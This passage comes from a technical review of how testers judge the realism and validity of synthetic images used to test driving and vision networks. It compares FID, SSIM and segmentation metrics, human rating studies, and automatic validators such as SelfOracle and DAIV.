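FID also mixes how images look with what they show. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into directions in feature space. For one popular generator, a single direction accounted for 24 percent of FID, and it mainly distinguished cluttered scenes from simple pictures of one subject. More computing steps improved the generator's individual images, according to an automatic quality score, but raised FID. Two thirds of the rise came from that direction, because the pictures became simpler than the real ones.

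Differences in scene content could badly distort an evaluation of synthetic weather. If a tester adds snow to highway photographs and compares them with photographs of real snow in a town, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rises because the highway has no houses or parked cars, even if the snow is realistic. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues that a single global comparison overlooks the number, size and type of objects in each image. It instead proposes comparing images within matching groups and adding a penalty for differences in composition. A tester can apply the same idea by comparing synthetic snow on highways only with real snow on highways.

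Lee and Kim note that the usual video counterpart of FID barely penalizes flicker. A translated video could therefore score well and still mislead networks like Rambo and Autumn, which compare successive frames.

Vashist and colleagues propose measuring distances between individual images instead. The average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one measures realism, and the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one measures variety. These metrics can disagree with FID. Extra training aimed at lowering FID cut one generator's score from 1.65 to 0.39, but the average distance from its images to the nearest real ones rose from 56.6 to 61.7.

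An average distance would also hide the 20 missing lanes, but a tester can sort the images by their individual distances and inspect those furthest from the real set. This works only if the features capture lane markings. It also fails if the real set includes unmarked roads, because the defective images may be close to those.

### Thirteen metrics compared with two driving systems

Even a metric that agrees with people may not predict how a driving system behaves. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, checked this for 13 metrics. They used two kinds of network, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulator images look real. They trained pix2pix on real photographs paired with maps that label each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, and CycleGAN on unpaired simulated and real images. They saved each network at about 10, 50 and 90 percent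 of its training to get translated images of different quality.

They ran the experiment on two tasks:

- For vehicle detection, the detector YOLOv3 processed 1,064 pairs of images. The real ones came from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and the simulated ones from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of some of those drives.
- For lane keeping, the steering network DAVE-2 processed 197 pairs from a 1/16-scale car on an 11-meter indoor track and from a simulator of it. The researchers matched these pairs by hand.

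The researchers measured each system's prediction error, its confidence, and its attention error, which is high when the pixels that most influenced the output don't show vehicles or the road. They then calculated how far each measure on a translated image deviated from its value on the real one. In lane keeping, translation generally reduced the deviations in prediction and attention error. In vehicle detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN reduced them.

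Three of the metrics compare whole sets. Besides FID and KID, they included the Inception Score, which uses no real images and rewards a set if Inception classifies its images confidently and into many classes. The correlations with the deviations were:

| Task and deviation | FID | KID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, prediction | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Vehicle detection, confidence | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
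| Vehicle detection, attention | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Lane keeping, prediction | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Lane keeping, confidence | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Lane keeping, attention | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

FID correlated fairly well with the steering network's behavior but poorly with the vehicle detector's, while KID was more consistent across the two. These correlations are weak evidence, though. If each is based on the six translated sets, as the procedure suggests, it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only two of the 18 do. The Inception Score should rise with image quality and so correlate negatively with error. Its reported correlations are positive, which is the wrong direction unless the table gives absolute values.

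The other ten metrics score single images. The next table shows how some of them correlated with the deviation in prediction error, as a range over the three versions of each translation network. It also includes two metrics that Lambertenghi and Stocco developed. The correlations should be negative for SSIM, because a higher SSIM means greater similarity, and positive for the others.

| Metric | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Lane, CycleGAN | Lane, pix2pix |
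|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Difference in network features | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| General segmentation | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Task-tuned segmentation, all classes | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Task-tuned segmentation, vehicles or road only | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

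SSIM was useful for lane keeping with CycleGAN but not for vehicle detection with CycleGAN. For vehicle detection with pix2pix it was misleading, because the images most similar to the reference had the larger errors. A tester who had validated SSIM only on lane keeping with CycleGAN would not have known that it was misleading for vehicle detection with pix2pix.

Lambertenghi and Stocco got the best results from a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, after fine-tuning it on each task's images. They compared its labels for the translated image with those for the original, counting only vehicles in one task and only the road in the other. This was the only metric whose correlation with prediction error was stable across both tasks. However, even the highest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in that error. The correlations with confidence were at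 most 0.21, and most of those with attention error were negative, which is the wrong direction.

This segmentation-based metric measures whether the translation preserved the important objects, not whether the image looks real. A car in absurd colors scores well as long as the segmentation network recognizes it. The metric is still valuable for metamorphic testing because it could catch many of the missing lanes. It also needs only a label map of the source image, not a matching photograph.

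### Measuring realism by the system's behavior

With matching real and synthetic images, a tester can skip the image metrics and compare the system's behavior directly. *RealEngine* (2025), a simulator that re-creates recorded driving scenes, scores the path that a driving model plans from real sensor data and the path it plans from simulated data. The gap is

gap = |score_real − score_sim| / max(score_real, score_sim).

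Scores of 0.80 and 0.79 give a gap of 1.25 percent, and RealEngine's gaps were around 1 percent. The comparison leaves out drives that scored zero, usually because the car crashed or left the road. Those are the cases in which a flaw in the simulated images would do the most harm.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures the reality gap separately for sensor data and driving. It uses 12 camera metrics and 3 laser metrics to compare synchronized real and simulated recordings, and Fréchet distance to compare the driven paths.

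Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, define agreement in behavior for individual images. A synthetic image x_s has output fidelity for a system F if some real image x_r of the same scenario satisfies

D(F(x_s), F(x_r)) ≤ ε,

where D measures the difference between two outputs and ε is the tolerance. If a network steers at 3.0 degrees in real fog and 3.4 degrees in synthetic fog, the synthetic image passes at a tolerance of 1 degree, even if people find the fog odd. The result holds only for that network. A network that always steers straight ahead would give every synthetic image a perfect score.

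Equal outputs can also have different causes. A network might rely on the lane markings in a photograph but on the edge of a building in the synthetic version. Safaei and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to each image that would alter the output. This shows which regions the output depends on, and they compare these regions between the two images. In one example, they adjusted an image generator so that a road-detection network's outputs for real and synthetic images would agree more closely. The error in the output fell from 0.0172 to 0.0044, but the difference between the regions the output depended on grew from 0.541 to 0.630.

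*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, applied this comparison to ten image generators and three perception networks. On 60 pairs from scenes that the generators had not been trained on, agreement in output was almost uncorrelated with the size of the difference between the decisive regions (−0.02 to −0.07). SSIM, measured against the simulator image that the generator was meant to reproduce, was informative for only one of the three networks.

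These results show that matching outputs do not establish matching causes, but the decisive regions are uncertain. Two methods of finding these regions disagreed for two of the three networks, and such noise lowers any correlation. The method did detect a false cue that the researchers had planted as a check. Using the method to improve the generators worked in the 2025 study but brought no significant gain in 2026.

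Images with synthetic weather should be compared with images of real weather, not with the clear source image. Suppose a network steers at 2 degrees on a clear road and 9 degrees in synthetic fog, which violates the metamorphic relation. If it steers at 3 degrees in real fog of the same density at the same spot, differences between the synthetic and real fog caused most of the change, and the reported violation is probably a false positive. If it steers at 8.5 degrees in the real fog, the network has a real problem with fog.

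Few testers have the pairs of clear and foggy photographs this check needs, because ACDC's pairs do not match exactly and fog chambers are short. Testers who have exact pairs can best use them to check the fog effect on a sample of scenes before applying it to thousands of photographs that have no foggy counterpart.

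## Human judgements of validity and realism

Testers without exact pairs of clear and foggy photographs can instead ask people about a sample of their images. To test an image's validity in Riccio and Tonella's sense, they ask what it shows. To test label preservation, they ask whether it means the same as the original. To test realism, or at least the part of it that people can see, they ask how real the image looks.

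### Why one answer cannot replace another

People can recognize an object in a picture that looks fake. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) showed participants rendered images that had made a classifier fail. The participants named the object correctly 98 percent of the time, but rated the realism of the change at only 6.35 out of 10 on average. The paper counts both results as evidence of realism, although the 98 percent shows only that the images kept their labels.

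An image can also score well because the transformation hardly changed it. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) describes a study in which 20 doctoral students with experience in software testing gave each image three scores from 0 to 5. Alignment measures whether the requested change happened, faithfulness whether everything else stayed the same, and validity whether the whole image is realistic. Two students scored each kind of change. Their average scores for adding snow to street scenes were:

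| Method | Alignment | Faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional weather transfer | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA with Stable Diffusion | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4V with Stable Diffusion | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM with Stable Diffusion | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

InstructPix2Pix, the editor that Baresi and colleagues also used, has nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and validity because it added almost no snow. Its three scores are close to 0, 5 and 5, the correct scores for the unaltered images that the researchers mixed in to catch careless raters. Averaging the three scores would put it first with 3.3, even though passing a test on its images is no evidence that a network can drive in snow.

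These methods are from 2024 or earlier, but some studies of newer editors still combine the questions. In *Intrinsic Layers* (2026), 66 people each chose the best of six image-editing results in 30 cases, weighing the background, the naturalness of the inserted object and the object's own features in a single vote. The 1,980 votes show which method people preferred, but not whether its images kept the background intact, which a metamorphic tester needs to know.

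### An audit of five generators

Riccio and Tonella asked people to name the content of 1,080 generated images. Five generators had made the images and flagged every one as misclassified by an image classifier. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers from which a generative network produces an image. DeepJanus traces a digit as curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. Each generator made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that were supposed to show a 5. All except DeepJanus, which could not handle complex photographs, also made 20 ImageNet pictures each that were supposed to show pizza.

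The researchers recruited 220 people through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them judged each image. For the digits, workers chose a number from 0 to 9 or answered that the image was not a digit. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted only workers who got it right. They discarded an image if one worker gave it a label and the other called it invalid.

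The published results correspond to these counts:

| Images | Reported errors | Raters agreed on validity | Both called it valid | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 500 | 478 | 459 | 362 |
| House numbers | 500 | 366 | 296 | 114 |
| ImageNet pictures | 80 | 70 | 64 | 61 |

On average, 96 percent of the handwritten digits and 81 percent of the house numbers that the generators produced were valid, excluding discarded images. But only 38 percent of the valid house numbers still showed a 5, so people confirmed 114 (23 percent) of the 500 errors reported on house numbers.

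The generators differed widely on the house numbers:

| Generator | Reported errors | Raters agreed on validity | Both called it valid | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 |

Of Sinvad's 74 images, 67 (90 percent) were valid, the second-best result, but only 6 of those 67 (9 percent) kept their label. Most of the valid images showed a different house number from the one Sinvad started with.

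### Why a reported error may be a correct answer

When Sinvad turns a 5 into a clear 1, a classifier that predicts 1 is right, but Sinvad still reports an error. If the classifier predicts 7, it has made a mistake, but the report wrongly gives 5 as the correct label. Riccio and Tonella do not state how often the classifier agreed with the people, so we cannot tell how many of the 61 valid Sinvad images with a changed label the classifier got right.

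The search tends to produce such changes because it favors images that make the classifier less confident in a 5, and the most direct way to do that with a good classifier is to make the image look less like a 5. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a related effect, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good.

The generators may not be the only cause of the low figures for house numbers. DLFuzz's changes are usually too small for people to see, and 99 percent of its valid handwritten digits kept their label, but only half of its valid house numbers did. House numbers come from small, blurry photographs that sometimes include neighboring digits, so some people may have misread the originals too. The study does not report how people labelled unaltered house numbers, which would have distinguished reading errors from changes made by the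 generators. Reading errors are still unlikely to explain why Sinvad's result is so much lower than DLFuzz's.

Discarding disagreements also makes the validity figures look more certain than they are. The two raters disagreed about 26 of Sinvad's 100 house-number images. The share of valid images would be 67 percent if all 26 were invalid and 93 percent if all were valid. For Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, the raters disagreed on 10 of 20, so the published 60 percent could be from 30 to 80 percent. Images that raters disagree on are often close to the boundary of validity, where testers most need information.

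Some studies record annotators' uncertainty. *CNS-Bench* has a middle answer, "partly class", for images that show only some features of the object or leave the annotator unsure. Weissl and colleagues use an ambiguity score, which is the share of images for which people were unsure whether the label was still right.

### Newer generators

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of audit with three types of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real, as UNIT does. The third type was a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

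They combined each model with the same search program, which altered the model's codes until a classifier changed its answer. They tried this on five tasks, starting from 100 images per model and task and leaving out those that the classifier already got wrong. In all, 364 people took part, two for each image. Each cell below gives the number of reported errors, then how many of those images both people called valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label. The counts are for the larger of two step sizes in the search:

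| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

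(The paper's text credits diffusion models with up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as GANs on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 37 against 5, or about 7 times.)

In total, people confirmed 363 of the 1,104 reported errors, or 33 percent. The diffusion model did best on the more complex pictures and worst on digits. On house numbers, it produced the most reported errors but the fewest confirmed ones, so a tester who compared the generators by failure count would have chosen the worst one.

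Across all tasks, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. The diffusion model's house numbers are an exception. The smaller step produced 66 reports, of which people confirmed 15 as errors, while the larger step produced 95, of which they confirmed 4.

They kept the disputed images in the total when calculating validity percentages, so their figures are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. With those images included, Sinvad's 90 percent on house numbers would be 67 percent.

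### Objects added to photographs and removed from them

When a test inserts an object into an image, realism depends on where the object is as well as how well it blends in. MetaIC, an earlier tool for testing image captioning programs, pastes an object into a photograph and checks whether the caption changes accordingly. Its images include a horse on a roof and a spoon larger than a person. *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead removes an object and fills the gap with a plausible background. The new caption should not mention any kind of object that the old caption didn't mention.

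Yu and colleagues had 24 people rate 4,000 images for naturalness, which they defined as how likely an image is to appear in the real world. Three people rated each image on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Images | Average naturalness |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 3.56 |
| Object removed (ROME) | 3.33 |
| Object inserted without overlap (MetaIC) | 1.41 |
| Object inserted with partial overlap (MetaIC) | 1.37 |

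People can confirm an error even when the image that caused it is unnatural. Two members of Yu and colleagues' team checked the captions by hand. For two of the five captioning programs, they confirmed about 98 to 99 percent of the errors MetaIC reported but only 86 to 88 percent of those ROME reported. Yu and colleagues explain that these two programs often ignore an object that MetaIC has put in an odd place, which counts as an error. A caption that leaves out a horse on a roof is incomplete, but it is weak evidence of how the program describes ordinary photographs. Confirming that the output is wrong therefore does not replace checking whether the input could occur.

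*ZeroComp* (2024) used a stricter comparison to test its method of blending virtual objects into photographs. In each trial, an observer saw the method's image beside a reference image containing the same object and clicked on the more realistic one. The 47 observers chose the method's image 45 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they could not tell the images apart. Choosing between two images avoids the problem that people may use a rating scale differently. But because both images contain the same object in the same place, the comparison cannot detect whether the object belongs there.

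Some testers measure realism without asking people. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) measures the naturalness of an inserted object by comparing the edges in the new image with those in the original background, which is similar to measuring SSIM against the source input. A small horse on a roof would score well despite being unrealistic, because it changes few edges.

### Ratings of driving scenes

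*AutoMT* showed 118 pairs of source and follow-up videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked them to rate how realistic each follow-up was, considering factors such as visual quality and consistency with the source. The average rating was 3.61 out of 5, and 64.5 percent of cases scored above neutral.

The drivers' comments show that they gave low ratings for different reasons. One follow-up video was blurry and unnaturally smooth, a problem of realism. In another, the image editor had removed trees while adding pedestrians, a problem of consistency. A third showed a pedestrian where one driver thought pedestrians rarely appear, which the researchers reasonably defend as a rare but possible event that a car must handle. Because a single rating covers all three cases, a tester cannot use it to decide which videos to discard.

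The 118 rated pairs also came only from cases that had passed three automatic checks, which 41 percent of the German cases and 48 percent of the Californian ones did. People might have rated the full set lower. The drivers did not rate any real videos as follow-ups, so it is unclear how far 3.61 is below the score of an ordinary recording. Even real images can score below full marks, as unaltered photographs did in Yu and colleagues' study, with 3.56 out of 4.

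*CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of driving images edited to show rare situations, has a better design. Five people rated 250 edited images and 75 real ones without knowing which were which, scoring visual realism separately from the physical plausibility of the events. For 228 of the edited images (91 percent), the median rating was at least 4 out of 5 on both scales. The edited images scored modestly below the real ones, and the researchers do not claim that the two look equivalent. They also accounted for the 250 images coming from only 29 original scenes, which makes the results less certain than 250 independent images would.

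Label preservation can depend on which object people are asked about. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to alter test images. People judged that 299 of 300 altered images kept their label. For driving scenes, the researchers asked about each kind of object separately. After they discarded answers without a consensus, the road was preserved in 98.9 percent of cases, vehicles in 100 percent and pedestrians in 84.6 percent. Such images may be good enough for a steering relation but not for one that requires a detector to find the same pedestrians. The pedestrian figure comes from only 13 usable questions, two of which had a negative answer, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent.

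Most of these studies used still images, which cannot show some of the defects that affect a moving car. *WorldLens* (2025), which evaluates programs that generate driving videos, includes the absence of severe flicker, tearing and warping in its criteria for realism. Someone who rates one frame at a time would miss the flicker that may have confused Rambo and Autumn. AutoMT's drivers did see videos, but each video lasted only one second (10 frames).

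### How much a rating depends on the rater

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If raters would agree on half the cases by chance and actually agree on 63.5 percent, κ is 0.135 / 0.5 = 0.27. This is the value for the drivers' realism ratings in *AutoMT*, which used a weighted version that counts near misses as partial agreement. It was hardly different (0.25) for their judgements of whether the car had behaved reasonably. The comparison between AutoMT's reports and human judgement therefore relies on people who often disagreed with each other.

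Low agreement does less harm to an average over many images than to a decision about one image. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.763, which its researchers call good, for ratings of how realistically cars and pedestrians moved in 12 videos. This value applies to the average of 44 people. The reliability r₁ of a single rater follows from the reliability r_k of the average of k raters:

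r₁ = r_k / (k − (k − 1)·r_k) = 0.763 / (44 − 43 · 0.763) ≈ 0.07.

One person's rating is therefore almost useless for telling these videos apart, although the average of 44 people's ratings is fairly dependable. The researchers had excluded seven of the original 51 participants for inattentive or systematically biased answers. It is sensible to exclude people who click at random, but exclusions can inflate agreement if they also remove people with unusual opinions.

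Many studies of test images have far fewer raters. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, seven people labelled about 100 images each, 699 in all, so each image apparently had only one rater and agreement could not be measured. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* reports that 44 percent of its handwritten digits were valid when the generator was not regularized to stay close to typical images, but this is 11 of 25 images, judged by two people. A few raters may be enough for easy questions. The five raters in *CoLT-Drive* agreed well on both scales (0.78 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

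The wording of the question and the time allowed, such as Hu and colleagues' 200 milliseconds, can also influence the answer. Asking whether an image is a valid 5 invites people to look for a 5 in an unclear shape, whereas asking which digit it shows does not.

Finally, raters need to know the task. Riccio and Tonella define validity by the judgement of domain experts, but employed crowd workers. This is reasonable for digits, which almost every adult can read, but would not be for Ghobari and colleagues' power lines, where an untrained person may not notice that a snow effect has erased a crack in an insulator. For a steering relation, the rater has to judge whether the correct steering angle has changed, which a licensed driver can do better than someone who has never driven.

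*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) replaces the human raters with a jury of vision-language models. The models judge separately whether the weather added to 40 clear-day driving photographs looks real and whether the scene's content is still the same. This makes it easy to rate many images, but a tester would first have to check the jury's answers against those of competent people.

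### Images that look real to people but not to a network

Even a large, careful survey measures only how images look to people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the DeepRoad team), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, present LanEvil++, a collection of simulated road images for testing lane detectors. Many of the images contain shadows, tire marks or other features that resemble lane markings. The team asked 100 people on a university campus to rate the naturalness of 150 of these images and 150 real ones from 1 to 5, after viewing each for three seconds. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98.

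A lane detector called LaneATT reacted very differently to the two kinds of image. The team trained it on each of three collections of real road photographs and tested it on similar photographs and on LanEvil++. They also trained it on LanEvil++ and tested it on the real photographs. The F1 scores, which combine the share of detected lanes that are correct with the share of actual lanes that the detector finds, were:

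| Real collection | Trained on real, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on simulated | Trained on simulated, tested on real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 | 48.3 | 91.6 |
| CULane | 76.7 | 56.0 | 69.3 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 | 58.3 | 89.2 |

The detector trained on TuSimple lost 48 points on images that people found almost as natural as photographs. The misleading features, which are designed to fool the detector, explain part of the loss. But when the team trained a smaller version of LaneATT on clean LanEvil++ images, these features lowered its score by only about 11 points. If they lower the score of the detector trained on TuSimple by a similar amount, roughly 37 points come from other differences. These could include the simulator's textures and lighting, but also its camera, road types and lane markings.

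Transfer from simulated to real images worked much better, with the detector trained on simulated images scoring only 5 points lower on TuSimple than the one trained there. The gap between real and simulated images therefore depends not just on the images but also on the network and its training data, neither of which a human rater can see.

A missed lane in one of these images is therefore weak evidence against a detector trained on real photographs, however natural the image looks. The tester should first run the detector on the same simulated road without the shadow. If it misses the lane there too, the shadow is not the cause. If it misses the lane only when the shadow is present, the shadow is probably responsible, although the detector might still cope with a real one.

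## Automatic filters for invalid test images

A large test run can report more failures than people have time to review, so testers also use validators, programs that accept or reject each generated image. The earliest validators for neural networks check whether an image resembles the training data. Later ones compare the image with its source or ask a vision-language model whether it is valid.

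### Redrawing an image to see whether it is familiar

A variational autoencoder (VAE), one of the models Maryam and colleagues used to generate images, can also check whether images are valid. It compresses each image into a code and reconstructs the image from that code. The code has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the VAE can learn only patterns that recur in its training images. If it is trained on the same data as the system under test, it accurately reconstructs images similar to that data but reconstructs other images poorly.

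*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced the validator SelfOracle, measures the difference between an image x and its copy x′ by the reconstruction error

d(x, x′) = (1/(W·H·C)) Σ (x[c,i,j] − x′[c,i,j])²,

where W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of color channels, and the sum runs over every pixel and channel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a copy that is off by 0.2 everywhere has an error of 0.04, and one that is off by 0.3 has an error of 0.09. SelfOracle rejects an image if the error exceeds a threshold, so a great deal depends on how the tester sets that threshold.

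Dola and colleagues set theirs with a second dataset. Their validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), uses a VAE that predicts a mean and a spread for each pixel, and scores an image by how probable it is under those predictions. They scored ordinary images along with images of the same size from unrelated categories, tried many thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

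F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of rejected images that really come from the unrelated dataset and R is the share of that dataset that the validator rejects. With clothing as the unrelated dataset, DAIV wrongly rejected 0.3 percent of handwritten digits and wrongly accepted 1.4 percent of the clothing. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as the unrelated images, the errors were 2.4 and 6.2 percent. But it is easy to tell a digit from a shirt, and low error rates on that task don't show that the threshold is right for a digit with a few odd marks on it.

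SelfOracle sets its threshold without a second dataset. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392 ≈ 0.038. If the tester accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is about 0.065, the value below which 99 percent of the distribution lies. At the 0.01 percent rate that Riccio and Tonella used, the threshold for the same curve would be about 0.086. The chosen rate applies only to images like those in the training data. It does not limit how many invalid images the validator accepts, and lowering it makes the validator accept more of them.

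### Where these validators disagree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with the human raters in their study, using the images on which the raters agreed. On average, a validator's verdict matched the raters' on 78 percent of the images, which they call a good match. The underlying counts are less encouraging:

| Images | Valid, accepted by DAIV | Valid, accepted by SelfOracle | Invalid, rejected by DAIV | Invalid, rejected by SelfOracle |
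|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 321 of 459 | 399 of 459 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| House numbers | 218 of 296 | 249 of 296 | 40 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| ImageNet pictures | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

People judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have scored 88 percent by the same average. All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle rejected came from one generator, DeepJanus. SelfOracle accepted all 65 invalid images from the other four generators, and DAIV accepted 55 of them.

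The validators caught DeepJanus's invalid house numbers only because they rejected nearly all its house numbers. DAIV accepted none of the 100 and SelfOracle accepted one, although people judged 61 percent valid. DeepJanus redraws each number as a black-and-white outline, which looks nothing like the color photographs in the training data. Whether the rejections were mistakes depends on the definition of validity. People can read many of these digits, but a street camera would rarely record such an image, so a tester who defines validity by the operational design domain (ODD) might consider the rejections correct.

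Both validators made the opposite error on Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, some of which were patchworks, accepting all 20 when people judged only 60 percent valid. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns edges, colors and textures from which it can redraw almost any picture. Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces as DAIV's second dataset, but the VAE redrew many of those well too, so the two datasets' scores overlapped and no threshold separated them cleanly.

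The validators also accepted 18 of DeepXplore's altered handwritten digits that people called invalid. DeepXplore's lighting effect had turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella do not say whether these are the same images, but a VAE can easily reconstruct a nearly uniform image with low error because it contains little detail. Fog that hides the whole road could pass a validator for the same reason.

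These programs classify an image as "in-distribution" if its small-scale features are common in the training data, even if neither the arrangement of those features nor the label makes sense. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although few still showed the original digit.

A high reconstruction error doesn't mean that an image is impossible either. SelfOracle was originally an alarm for use inside a car. In one simulated drive, with a network trained in sunny conditions, the error rose moderately in light rain and crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. The alarm was correct, but a tester who used the same threshold to filter test images would discard the heavy-rain images and miss the failure. If the car's ODD includes rainy nights, the test should find that failure.

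Dola and colleagues suggest building the detector into the product, so that unfamiliar images trigger an error response and never reach the network. Testers could then reasonably limit tests of the network to familiar images, as long as they test the detector itself on a much wider range. For a car, they would also have to check what the car does after the error response.

### Comparing the road before and after

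A validator can instead compare the follow-up image with its source. Baresi and colleagues did this with OC-TSS (one-class targeted semantic segmentation), a metric that Lambertenghi and Stocco had developed. A segmentation network marks the road in both images, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how well the two regions match. To find a threshold, Baresi and colleagues sorted 150 simulator images into straight roads, left turns and right turns, then compared the scores within and between the groups. They chose 0.9, a deliberately strict value.

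They then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether both images showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| Validator's verdict | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that the validator wrongly accepted 3 percent of all 87 pairs and wrongly rejected 18 percent. Only 6 percent of the 51 pairs it accepted were invalid, but 44 percent of the 36 it rejected were valid. The validator also rejected 18 of the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, so its rejections include many borderline cases.

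The score gives little weight to the distant road, which takes up few pixels. On a straight, flat road, the share of road pixels beyond a distance d is (d₀/d)², where d₀ is the distance to the nearest visible part of the road. If d₀ is 5 meters, only 5 percent of the pixels lie beyond 22 meters. If the score is the usual ratio of the overlap to the combined area, an image editor could move everything beyond 22 meters sideways, turning a straight road into one with a bend ahead, and the pair would still score 0.9.

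The segmentation network can also fail to find the road in thick dust. The score then drops and the validator rejects the image, even though the road has not moved. The driving network may also fail on that image, and the test would then discard that failure.

### Thirteen metrics and some human labels

Ghobari and colleagues combined 13 image-comparison metrics in a tool called HiL-TV, which classifies image pairs as valid or invalid. The metrics include SSIM, visual information fidelity (VIF), differences in network features and a VAE's reconstruction error. People first label some of the pairs, and a classifier trained on those pairs' metrics predicts the labels of the rest. The tool keeps predictions with confidence above a chosen limit, such as 0.8, requests human labels for a small batch of the others, and retrains the classifier. It repeats this until every pair has a label.

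In a comparison that gave each method the same number of human labels, HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97 percent on the power-line photographs and the public car images. Validators that used only VIF or only the VAE error did clearly worse. The amount of human work needed differed a lot between the two datasets. The last column below leaves out the pairs that people labeled, which count as correct because the experiment took those labels from the reference answers:

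| Images | Labeled by people | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of the tool's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines (6,493 pairs) | 19.5% | 96% | 95.0% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 98.2% |
| Public images (1,574 pairs) | 48.8% | 96% | 92.2% |
| Public images | 82.1% | 99% | 94.4% |

Labeling a fifth of the pairs to validate the rest is worthwhile for the power-line company. The public images required labels for about half the pairs to reach the same accuracy. The experiment also did not simulate the mistakes that real labelers would make.

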